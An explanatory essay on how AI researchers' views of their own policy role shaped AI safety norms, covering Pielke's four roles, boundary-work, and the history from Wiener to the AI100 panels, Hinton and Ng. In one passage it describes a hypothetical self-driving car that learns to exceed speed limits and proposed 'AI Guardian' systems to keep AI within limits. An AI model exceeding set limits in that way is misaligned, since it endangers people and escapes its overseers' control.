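# How AI researchers' beliefs about their own policy role shaped safety norms

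## What is a policy role, and what is a safety norm?

AI researchers design, train and study AI systems in universities and companies. They have disagreed for decades about whether they should address the social consequences of their work. A researcher's policy role is what that researcher thinks they should do about public rules for AI, whether that is to do nothing, supply facts, advise or campaign. A safety norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what AI researchers and companies should do to prevent harm. A field whose members think they should stay out of policy will probably develop different safety norms from one whose members campaign.

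In the 2010s several leading researchers rejected general regulation of AI. In 2023 some of the best-known people in the field warned the public about dangers as grave as human extinction, while others equally prominent thought the warnings were mistaken. By 2026 staff at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, were asking governments for a way to slow down. Beliefs clearly changed, but it is harder to establish whether they affected anything else, and answering that requires some ideas from sociology and political science.

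### Four policy roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, summarises four roles from his book *The Honest Broker*. He calls them ideal types, simplified models that real people only approximate. The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy, though Pielke doubts that anyone can do this for long, since funders expect relevance. The science arbiter only answers factual questions from a decision-maker. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. The honest broker tries to clarify or widen the range of options and leaves the choice to someone else.

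Suppose a government is deciding whether a company should need a licence before it trains a very large AI model. A pure scientist publishes a paper on how a model's abilities grow with the computing power used to train it, and leaves the licensing question to others. A science arbiter waits for the regulator to ask a question that evidence can inform, such as whether computing power predicts dangerous abilities well enough to serve as a threshold. The arbiter might answer "only roughly", without saying whether the threshold is a good idea. An honest broker compares licensing with alternatives such as compulsory testing before release, liability after harm, or no new rule, and explains what each would probably cost and prevent. An issue advocate argues for or against licensing. A researcher who testifies against licensing narrows the choice as much as one who testifies for it, though people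 tend to see only the latter as an activist.

Pielke adds a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who disguises advocacy as neutral science. "The science shows that we must license large models" and "the science is too immature for licensing" both have this form. Each combines a technical claim with an unstated judgement about how much risk to accept. Pielke considers stealth advocacy the fastest way to politicise science. It is hard to identify from outside, though, because a sincere researcher may make such a judgement without noticing.

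An honest broker must have no stake in the outcome, according to *Devaluing Science*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis. In a talk that The Working Waterfront reported, Pielke imagined asking local people to recommend a restaurant. If one of them sent him to McDonald's, he would want to know whether that person owned stock in the company. Many AI experts work for companies that a licensing requirement would burden or protect, so it is fair to ask whether they have a stake in the outcome.

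Pielke recommends committees because one person rarely knows enough and everyone has biases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is an AI example. It summarises where researchers around the world agree on what safety research should come first. This is mostly arbitration, but real documents mix roles. The Consensus also observes that market incentives failed to prevent some incidents that researchers had predicted and knew how to mitigate, which leans towards public rules without naming one.

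Some critics doubt that neutrality is the right aim. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, draws on Charles Lindblom's idea of the thoughtful partisan, who admits that all analysis serves some constituency and still tries to help with collective problem-solving. The disagreement reflects different views of democracy. According to a review in American Scientist, Pielke names one view after James Madison, in which interests compete and scientists are advocates like any others. He names the other after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, in which experts clarify the options so that decision-makers can choose. Two AI researchers with different views of democracy could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to sign a petition.

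### Boundary-work

A researcher who says "that's a policy question, not a technical one" is claiming a role as well as describing a question. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this kind of argument "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Scientists do boundary-work when they attribute selected characteristics to science to set it apart from other activities, usually in front of the public or politicians. Gieryn asked what people use this distinction for, whereas philosophers had long searched for the feature that makes something science. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed empirical, useful facts when his rivals were clergymen and abstract theory when they were engineers.

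Gieryn's closest parallel to AI comes from 1982. American officials feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American science, and the Department of Defense had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optics conference. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded with a report that separated the production of knowledge in universities from its use by industry and government. The panel argued that university science had played a very small part in the leakage. It blamed equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, and concluded that the government should leave university research unrestricted. Yet the panel blurred this separation when it discussed money, telling legislators that American technological leadership rested on basic science and hinting that funding had lagged.

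In Gieryn's account, scientists use boundary-work to extend their authority into another profession's territory, to exclude rivals, and to protect their autonomy. In the last case, it also shifts blame for bad consequences onto outsiders. Gieryn did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Science really is both pure and applied, and scientists' interests guide which true description they choose. Likewise, showing that a boundary was convenient for an AI researcher does not show that the researcher was insincere or wrong.

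Later scholars, as the online archive STS Infrastructures recounts, took the idea to the line between scientific and political tasks when scientists advise regulators. AI has a live dispute of this sort. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the *International AI Safety Report*, argues that the prevailing framing of safety frustrates both discussion and policy, and recommends system safety, an approach that treats safety as a property of a technology together with the people and institutions around it. A lot hangs on the definition. If safety is a property of models, machine-learning researchers are the natural experts. If it is a property of the whole arrangement, then regulators, safety engineers and affected members of the public have a claim to speak too. (Moving the line is boundary-work as much as holding it.)

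### Epistemic communities, exit and voice

Researchers rarely change a rule alone. In *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Members share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Expertise alone doesn't qualify a group, because members of a profession may share standards of evidence without sharing values and causal beliefs.

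By that definition, AI researchers as a whole are probably not an epistemic community, since they disagree about whether advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A network within the field could be one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues of the AI safety community that grew out of effective altruism (a movement about doing the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly). They observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They concluded that close networks and shared jargon gave the community influence but also created a risk of monoculture, in which everyone reasons alike and errors persist.

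Such a community may need less agreement than the definition suggests. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control and found several factions, which shared common ground against their rivals.

In Haas's account, these networks begin to gain power when governments are uncertain about a problem and ask experts to interpret it. The experts also shape what governments take their own interests to be. If some of the experts then win posts in advisory or regulatory bodies, their view can outlast the situation that led governments to consult them.

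For most AI researchers, their employer is a more immediate audience than a government. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways members respond to an organisation they find objectionable: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and trying to change things. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to the book, notes that exit can improve an organisation by signalling dissatisfaction, and that voice often demands more of members. But a company may not learn why someone left, or may be glad they did. Managers also have more reason to listen to staff who could easily find work elsewhere, so the possibility of exit can strengthen voice. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens with an example of exit in AI, where DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis advises researchers to "vote with their feet". An open letter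 from employees to their own management is an example of voice. Neither is yet a policy role, which begins when a researcher tries to influence public rules.

### Three kinds of safety norm

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A norm differs from other rules because it carries a sense of "oughtness", and people who break it meet disapproval. Nobody can observe this sense directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications people offer. Their example is the United States, which explained at length why it had to keep land mines in South Korea. It would have had nothing to explain without an emerging norm against land mines. A norm can therefore exist while someone is breaking it, and the evidence for a norm has to be separate from the behaviour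 the norm is supposed to explain.

Carnegie Endowment (2017) warned that policy discussions often apply the word "norm" to instruments that are not norms. A company can easily publish a set of AI principles. A better sign that the principles have become a norm is that the company and its competitors feel obliged to defend themselves when they depart from them.

AI safety norms take three main forms. The first is publishing rules, which cover what researchers release and what they check beforehand. The code in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would turn the informal habit of sharing ideas on forums into a duty to share research materials publicly. Pre-publication review, which checks research for possible harm before release, can conflict with that duty because it may lead researchers to withhold material, though there are respectable reasons for both norms.

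Company practice covers what a developer commits to do, or does by habit, when building and releasing models. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which the company wrote and can change, ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites this policy.

Law is different because a state enforces it. Examples are the European Union's AI Act and the code of practice that negotiators were drafting in early 2025 to guide how the Act handles systemic risk from general-purpose models. A statute is not a norm in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because it binds even people who see nothing improper in breaking it. But a law can turn an existing expectation into a duty or create a new expectation.

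Conference organisers and journal editors set publishing rules, executives set company practice, and legislators make law. Researchers have a great deal of control over publishing rules, because most of the organisers and editors are researchers themselves, but they have much less control over law. Good evidence that their beliefs shaped a conference's rules is therefore very weak evidence that they shaped a statute.

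### How to tell whether a belief shaped a norm

*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credits the AI safety community with influencing AI governance, citing the growing number of national AI safety institutes and the recurring AI safety summits. It attributes this success to evaluation methods that yield quantifiable results and to proposals that fit into existing regulation. This may be right, but the record would look much the same if governments had wanted safety institutes anyway and picked the advisers whose proposals were easiest to adopt.

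There are always several rival explanations for a link between researchers' beliefs and a safety norm. A startling new model can change the minds of researchers and legislators in the same month without either group persuading the other. A company that stands to gain from a rule may hire and promote people who favour it, so that the company's interests lie behind both the belief and the norm. When an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, the result is called regulatory capture, and sincere believers on the staff may have contributed nothing to it. Public pressure may also force a norm through, with researchers supplying the reasons afterwards.

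In *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2013) explains why the effects of ideas are hard to separate from those of material interests. Public statements mislead because leaders have strong incentives to present self-interested choices as good policy, both at the time and in their memoirs. Their reasoning can't be observed directly. Their ideas also tend to match the material interests of the people they represent, because voters and organisations choose representatives who already share their goals. A company presumably chooses its head of research in the same way.

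The claim that a belief shaped a norm gains support if the belief came first, if named people brought it into the decision, and if rival causes explain the result less well. Jacobs calls the first condition a hoop test, meaning that failing it seriously weakens the claim but passing it does not establish the claim. Passing is not enough because decision-makers can always pick whichever existing idea suits them.

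To trace the carriers of ideas, Jacobs draws on Margaret Weir's comparison of how Keynesian economics entered American and British government. American agencies, with many political appointees and rapid turnover, let Keynesian economists in during the 1930s. The British Treasury, staffed by career officials, kept them out until the Second World War. In both countries, Keynesian policies followed the economists' entry. An equivalent study of AI would name whoever drafted the conference rule or advised the minister, and give evidence of what that person believed beforehand. Contact alone is not enough to show influence. Alastair Iain Johnston found that Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes before China took a more constructive line on arms control, but he concluded that the ideas they met there were not responsible for the change.

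Ruling out rival explanations takes the most work, and it is easiest when people's beliefs and interests favor different choices. Jacobs's example is the British pension scheme of 1925. Ministers, who faced elections, first proposed building up a fund in advance, which was the less popular option. Unelected civil servants rejected it because they thought politicians would raid the fund, and the option was dropped. Electoral self-interest does not explain this sequence well. In AI, a researcher's support for a rule is better evidence that beliefs mattered if the rule would cost their employer money than if it would hurt competitors. Private records also help, though people argue strategically in private too. Haas would also compare countries with and without an active expert community, and the periods before and after the community was active.

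A change of mind doesn't show whether a researcher's beliefs are sincere. Beliefs that stay the same while incentives change look sincere, and Jacobs cites Judith Goldstein's finding that American leaders kept cutting tariffs even as the country's trade position worsened. But sincere beliefs can also change, because people learn. A researcher who once opposed regulation and now favours it may have responded to a surprising result or to a new employer, and often the only way to tell is by the order of events in that person's career.

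Methodologists have not settled how to judge a cause within a single case. The philosopher Yafeng Wang (2026) offers what he calls a partial solution: examining the details of the outcome as well as the fact that it happened. For AI rules, this would mean reading the text closely. If a law contains an unusual threshold or definition that only one group of researchers had proposed, that detail is much stronger evidence of their influence than the law's existence.

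## Why did leading AI researchers once reject general regulation?

In the 2010s many leading AI researchers thought governments should not regulate AI as a single subject. Some of their several reasons have held up much better than others. Most accepted rules for particular uses, such as medical devices or driverless cars, and few argued that the field should ignore the consequences of its work. People in computing had been publicly debating those consequences since the 1940s.

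### Refusals and quarrels, 1947 to 1986

The mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War, as Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for one of his wartime papers to help with a guided missile. Wiener (1947) made his refusal public in *A Scientist Rebels*. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that handing over scientific information could have grave consequences, and that scientists who work on weapons give power to the people they least trust with it. He did not expect to publish anything more "which may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He knew the company could get the paper from the government anyway, and called his protest pro forma. He also disliked military secrecy, because he thought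 that in peacetime it would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science. His remedy involved no law. Each scientist would decide what to release, which amounts to pre-publication review with a single reviewer.

A later quarrel within AI was over *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a 1976 book by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, the book set out to show that computers ought not to do certain things and that scientists ought not to do certain kinds of research. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a hostile review. Weizenbaum wrote in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that McCarthy attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics and warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments at MIT lay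 behind it.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum also disagreed about psychotherapy by computer. McCarthy saw no objection to it if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. In his book, Weizenbaum had also attacked military funding. He thought the main sponsor of speech-recognition research regarded it as a step towards an automated battlefield, and he expected governments to use the results for eavesdropping.

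Weizenbaum had written that people who know who they are do not need to ask what they should do. McCarthy reasonably found this menacing, because he thought it would take a priesthood to apply it to any real case. Weizenbaum replied that nobody needs an expert's guidance on moral questions. If he was right, an AI researcher who condemns a line of research has the same moral authority as anyone else. Neither man gave way. In September Weizenbaum (1976) wrote to a Stanford colleague that McCarthy seemed disinclined to change the review.

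Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, founded in Palo Alto in 1981 out of alarm about the role of computers in nuclear war, gave dissenters an organisation. A few years later they opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, known as Star Wars. In late 1985 an assistant professor in Berkeley's computer science division circulated a petition against it, and *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* (1985) preserves the text. The signers' technical claim was that a defence reliable enough to protect the population was not feasible in the foreseeable future. Their main political claim was that a more limited system would speed up the arms race and hinder arms control. They promised not to apply for or accept the programme's money, and said they hoped to persuade the public and Congress. In Pielke's terms, this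 was open rather than stealth issue advocacy.

Eight people signed at Berkeley, including the eminent theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum. Similar petitions elsewhere merged into a national one, and by October 1986 its organisers counted nearly 7,000 faculty members and graduate students as signers. Some academics who shared the signers' doubts opposed the boycott. Jack Ruina, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, wrote in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* that he was deeply concerned about the programme's goals, but he urged extreme caution in restraining university research or pressuring colleagues.

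This record shows that detachment was never universal in computing, but it is weaker evidence about AI researchers in particular. Wiener wrote before the field had a name, Karp and Blum worked on the theory of computation, and the best-known figure for the national petition is that nearly 60 percent of the faculty in 20 leading physics departments signed it. These dissenters objected to particular uses, mostly military, and withheld their own labour. They did not ask for regulation of computing in general, so a researcher in 2016 could have admired all of them and still thought a general AI law was a bad idea.

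### The panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell. Its 25 members included Barbara Grosz of Harvard, the driverless-car pioneer Sebastian Thrun, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and Andrew Ng, then a young Stanford professor. AAAI asked them to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines and to consider whether research guidelines, or policies to constrain autonomous systems, would be worthwhile.

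*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs' interim report from August 2009, described overall scepticism among the panel's members about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control. The members nevertheless agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. They also worried about some nearer dangers, such as malicious software that learns about its victims, and about who would be liable when an autonomous system did something unforeseen and costly. The report took no position on regulation.

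The focus group on long-term concerns suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems. This is hard to reconcile with the group's suggestion that technical work would improve understanding of how likely an intelligence explosion was, because the group was ready to announce that the probability was low before anyone had done that work. Experts often have to give a provisional judgement, though, and the public was hearing a good deal about robots from films. Reassuring the public was still a policy role of a sort, since public alarm can lead to regulation.

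Horvitz and Selman also engaged in some boundary-work, attributing the radical views to lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors, while the panel consisted of leading AI researchers. Yet the idea of an intelligence explosion had at least some of its roots in technical circles. In its own terms of reference, AAAI traced the idea to I. J. Good, a statistician, and mentioned Vernor Vinge, a mathematician as well as a novelist.

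The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs had that meeting in mind but stressed the differences. The biologists had faced sudden developments and recently halted some of their own experiments. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace many in the field found disappointing.

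It is unclear whether anyone called for a pause in research. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, an AI researcher on the panel, wrote that some had done so before the group decided there was no reason yet to halt research. The interim report doesn't mention this. AAAI's list of Asilomar attendees doesn't include Oren Etzioni, but the members had talked by email and telephone for months beforehand, so he may well have heard the proposal then.

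### What "misguided" meant in 2016

Horvitz wanted the work to continue for a very long time and took the idea to Stanford, which agreed to host a study every five years for a century under the name AI100 (Horvitz, 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). The seventeen-member first panel, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016).

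The panel's consensus was that attempts to regulate "AI" in general "would be misguided", because AI isn't any one thing and so has no clear definition, and because the risks differ greatly between domains. People have often quoted that sentence without the ones that follow it, in which the panel expected various industries to need their own regulations for software that uses AI, and wanted government to have the expertise to write them. The report noted without criticism that the Food and Drug Administration already regulated medical devices that use AI and that the Federal Aviation Administration controlled drones. The panel's three formal recommendations were more technical expertise at all levels of government, fewer legal obstacles to outside research on the fairness and safety of AI systems, and more money for studying AI's effects on society.

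So these researchers did not think policy was none of their business. They were advising governments, and their advice was to regulate by sector. One of them, the law professor Ryan Calo, had published *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* two years earlier, which makes it hard to read the consensus as a dislike of public authority. (A White House report that autumn took a similar line on broad regulation.)

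Other parts of the report were more defensive. The panel thought pressure for "more" and "tougher" regulation was inevitable, and warned that misunderstanding, amid scare-mongering, could turn people against technologies that might benefit everyone. It found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Much of this resembles the AAAI panel's 2009 conclusions, perhaps partly because many of the same people were involved. Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe sat on both panels. Four of the seven members of the standing committee that framed the 2016 study, including Horvitz, had also been on the AAAI panel. The two reports are therefore weaker evidence of a field-wide view than reports from two independent panels would have been.

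The report also left out military applications because it concentrated on life in a typical North American city. This was a sensible limit for a first study, but it excluded the subject on which Wiener, Weizenbaum and the Star Wars petitioners had spoken out. The Etzionis, who endorsed the "misguided" sentence, did discuss autonomous weapons. They thought it seemed sensible to pause development of these weapons until nations could agree on limits, and cited a 2015 open letter that many AI researchers had signed. For AI as a whole, they opposed even self-imposed controls on the speed of development.

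### Does AI need a definition before a law can govern it?

The lack of a definition makes it hard to write a statute that applies to "AI". A broad definition would cover spam filters and chess programs, while a narrow one would go out of date. The panel also described the "AI effect", in which people stop calling a technology AI once they get used to it, so the label keeps moving to newer technology. It placed a pocket calculator and a human brain on a single spectrum of intelligence, which would not help a regulator decide what counts as AI.

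But the panel still defined AI well enough to write a report about it, and it thought the lack of a precise definition had probably helped the field grow. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar observation about research and offered a working definition. A law can work without a theory of intelligence if it has a test for whether a company has a duty, and the test can be based on something measurable, such as the computing power used to train a model. Such thresholds are crude, and lawyers will argue about them, as they do about most legal thresholds. The objection applies to badly drafted general laws but doesn't rule out better ones.

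The argument for regulating AI sector by sector is more substantial. A wrong film recommendation and a wrong cancer diagnosis have little in common, and the agency that understands medicine is the best judge of the diagnosis. Brundage and Bryson disagreed that AI policy was premature, but they agreed that much of it already existed in this piecemeal form. They distinguished between policies aimed at AI-based technologies, such as state rules on driverless cars, policies that affect AI indirectly, such as patent law, and policy areas such as education, where officials should at least know what AI might do. They called the result a patchwork and wanted governments to make it more coherent.

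The sectoral argument assumes, though, that each application needs its own AI system. In 2016 the panel could write that every application needed years of specialised research and a "unique construction". If one system reads X-rays and another approves loans, a different regulator can inspect each. The panel's description stopped being accurate once a single language model could draft a contract, write software and discuss a patient's symptoms. A fault in such a model appears at once in every sector that uses it, and no sector's regulator is responsible for the company that trained it.

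The panel had already noticed a small version of this problem. Programmers often build software from library components that are not specific to any application. The panel thought it neither feasible nor desirable to hold every developer of such components to the standards for the most critical uses, but it thought letting critical systems use the components without regulation was equally inadvisable. It called the trade-off difficult and did not resolve it. General-purpose models have since made this situation the norm. Sectoral rules still make sense for specific uses, since a hospital's duties should differ from a bank's, but they do not cover the development of the models themselves, a gap the panel had little reason to expect.

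Five years later, the second AI100 panel still largely agreed with the first. In *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?* (2021), the panel described AI as a constellation of capabilities and noted that the United States regulates it as separate products. It acknowledged that addressing specific issues such as data use across industries could make regulation more consistent, but thought it "still too early to formulate an informed policy along these lines". It differed from the first panel in wanting governments to invest significantly more in regulation. It also thought companies' statements of AI principles, which had become very common, were of limited use if they did not fit with government oversight and enforcement. By then more than 60 countries had national AI initiatives, and the European Union was proposing the kind of general framework the 2016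 panel had advised against.

### The price of restriction

Horvitz wrote in 2014 that machine learning could improve healthcare and reduce its cost, and that slow adoption of methods that already worked was causing unnecessary deaths. He expected such missed opportunities to keep outweighing some people's concerns about AI. He also asked how public anxiety about loss of control, which some thought premature or mistaken, might slow or shut down important research. The Etzionis gave a longer list of benefits, from detecting cancer and credit-card fraud to finding survivors in disaster zones. They reported that in one experiment a surgical robot stitched an intestine without human help in 60 percent of trials and did neater work than the surgeons.

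This reasoning is relevant to a proposal to slow down AI as a whole, but it is a much weaker objection to a narrower rule. A duty to test the largest models before release, for instance, would not have kept a stitching robot out of the operating theatre. The Etzionis, however, were answering people such as the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who had proposed a government agency to certify the safety of AI programs. Such a scheme might have delayed the robot.

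Brundage and Bryson objected that researchers were treating "policy" as if it meant restriction. Governments had funded much of the field, including both the research that led to Apple's voice assistant Siri and a driverless-car competition that helped attract corporate investment. Governments also write standards that let companies' products work together. Since society was already governing AI, Brundage and Bryson thought the important question was how it did so.

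Unlike most people on either side, the 2016 panel offered some evidence on regulation. It cited a study by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan that compared privacy rules in the United States and four European countries. In Spain and France, which had strict and detailed rules, companies concentrated on avoiding penalties. In the United States and Germany, more ambiguous goals, tough transparency requirements and meaningful enforcement led companies to take more responsibility for privacy themselves. Mulligan was on the AI100 standing committee, so she was not a disinterested outsider. The finding is still a case against detailed rules, but hardly one against general regulation, since broad legal mandates were part of what had worked.

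How much weight the drawbacks of regulation deserve also depends on the size of the danger it is meant to reduce. Almost no delay to a cancer test is justified if catastrophe is centuries away, but the judgment is much harder if it might be a decade away. Horvitz's comparison therefore depended on a view of the risk, and the drawbacks alone aren't enough to decide whether to regulate.

Self-interest is an obvious rival explanation. Horvitz worked for Microsoft, Ng for Baidu and Demis Hassabis for Google, and the 2016 panel included members from Microsoft Research and X, Alphabet's research laboratory. The panel's report recorded that Google, Facebook and Amazon had lobbied against being designated as critical infrastructure, which could have exposed them to regulation. But the AAAI panel was already sceptical about loss of control in 2009, before technology companies rushed into AI, and most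 of the 2016 panel worked in universities. So the belief that the danger was remote probably didn't come from the companies' money. The view on regulation is harder to date. It appears in the 2016 report but not the 2009 one, and companies were investing heavily in AI by 2016, so the timing doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

### "Not an expert on social policy"

In December 2018, WIRED interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who was then at Google and the University of Toronto and whose work on neural networks had done much to make the boom possible. On regulation, he described himself as an expert on getting the technology to work and "not an expert on social policy". He then said his technical expertise was relevant to one point, which was that regulators should not require an AI system to explain its decisions, because that would be a disaster. He argued that people can't explain how they make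 most of their decisions either, and that regulators should judge a system by its performance, for example by testing it for bias.

Hinton's position is more consistent than it may seem. He was separating questions he could help with from questions he couldn't, and he counted explanations among the first. That was partly right, because a neural network's output depends on a very large number of learned numerical weights, and a short verbal account of them may be a story invented after the fact. But whether a bank may use such a network to refuse somebody a loan depends on what the applicant is owed, and on how much accuracy society would give up so that people can challenge decisions about them. Hinton knew no more about that than the applicant did. In Pielke's scheme, he went from science arbiter to issue advocate within a few sentences, probably without noticing.

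Not all of Hinton's colleagues shared the technical side of his view, so a minister who heard only from him would have mistaken a contested opinion for the scientific consensus. The AAAI panel had listed machines that could better explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties to people as one of its short-term opportunities, and Horvitz returned to the idea in 2014.

Researchers' modesty about policy was reasonable in itself. Training neural networks doesn't teach them administrative law, and a field that confidently gave orders to legislators would have been worse. But the 2016 panel had described a shortage of technical knowledge in government. Officials without that knowledge, it warned, might refuse a promising application, or "simply take the word of industry technologists" and approve a bad one. If researchers stay out because they don't understand policy, and officials don't understand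 the technology, the decision is left to whoever participates, which usually includes companies. The panel recommended that governments hire experts, which requires some researchers to make a career of policy, or at least work in it for a few years.

Researchers also tended to cite their lack of expertise in social policy when declining to support a rule, but seldom when advising against one. Hinton later changed his mind about the dangers and spoke in favour of regulation, with no more training in social policy than he had in 2018.

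### How remote was the danger?

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of the view that it was too early to worry. In a February 2015 interview, which appears in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He didn't know whether it might become a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was so far off that he could not see how to work on it productively. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not mind other people setting up committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one, though he had already served on one at Asilomar. In the same talk, he took seriously the possibility that robots would replace people's jobs, which he thought was a much nearer problem.

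Hassabis took a milder position. In 2016, around the time his company's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, he told the BBC he thought it was "much too early" for regulation. Brundage and Bryson, who quote him, replied that AI was already affecting billions of people through search engines, maps and telephones, and that policy can matter most in a technology's early stages.

The Etzionis were calm for a different reason. They argued that machines have no goals or motivations of their own, and wrote that it was hard to see why driverless cars would unite to march on Washington. But in the same article they described how a driverless car that learns from experience might notice other cars exceeding the speed limit and start to speed as well. Such a car could be dangerous without any desire to rebel, and the Etzionis proposed a second layer of AI systems, "AI Guardians", to keep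 the first within set limits. The absence of human motives therefore makes an uprising of resentful robots much less likely, but it is poor evidence of safety.

Ng's comparison combines a forecast that the danger is far off with a claim that researchers can't yet do useful work on it. The claim about research has held up poorly. The Singapore Consensus lists many things that safety researchers can usefully do now, and researchers had already begun some of them when Ng spoke. The forecast is still disputed, because nobody has seen AI escape human control on a large scale. But "hundreds of years" was only an impression, as Ng half admitted, and few of the people who now reject the warnings would base their argument on a delay of centuries.

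The Mars comparison also assumes that the problem would arrive slowly, since settlers would see the planet filling up and have decades to react. Waiting is a good policy under those conditions, but a poor one if dangerous abilities might appear within a year or two, because legislation can easily take longer than that. As the 2021 panel put it, "AI moves quickly and governments move slowly". The forecast of gradual progress was therefore more important to the case against early regulation than its modest place in the documents suggests. It directly supported the argument from remoteness, and it also supported the cost argument, because little is lost by waiting when a danger is gradual. The sectoral argument relied on a related forecast, that AI systems would stay specialised. Only the arguments from definition and expertise needed no forecast.

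In AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)*, the 2016 panel expected advances to come gradually, without "sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", and thought this would make it easier for society to adapt. It added that small improvements in techniques, computing power or data could occasionally lead to game-changing applications. That qualification proved important when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The underlying methods were several years old, and much of the improvement had come from more computing power and data. The technical progress could fairly be called gradual, but the change was sudden for teachers, who found that software could write their pupils' essays.

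The report's panel also thought that machines with self-sustaining long-term goals were unlikely in the near future. Companies now sell AI agents that work towards an assigned goal for hours with little supervision. A defender of the panel could answer that people still assign the goals, which is some way from a machine having intentions of its own. The panel overestimated progress in transport, however. It expected driverless vehicles to be commonplace soon and to make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete in a typical city by 2030. As of late 2026, driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of cities, but they have not ended traffic jams.

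These errors suggest that nobody was good at this kind of forecasting, rather than that the panel was trying to reassure people, since a panel with that aim would hardly have exaggerated how soon cars would drive themselves. The field had a history of promising too much, and its funding dried up in the 1980s after it fell short of expectations, so researchers who had lived through that had good reason to be sceptical of dramatic claims. But a poor forecasting record is a reason to doubt predictions of slow progress as well as fast. Researchers who said it was "too early" also rarely named the development that would make it time to act. Hassabis thought it too early for regulation in 2016, and the 2021 panel thought it too early for a cross-industry policy fourteen months before ChatGPT. Without such a condition, the claim can't be proved wrong in any particular year, so people can keep making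 it until it is too late to act.

Some of the people involved had begun to change their minds before the AI100 panel published anything. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2015, Selman recalled that the panel he had chaired with Horvitz generally felt that AI needed careful study but was not an urgent concern, and that the warnings came from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction of AI researchers" felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that perceptual input would be available, and now it was. Deep learning had made this possible by combining ideas from the 1980s with several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman noted that nobody had predicted this, and that many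 researchers had moved away from neural networks. The 2016 panel therefore forecast gradual progress shortly after an advance that had surprised the field.

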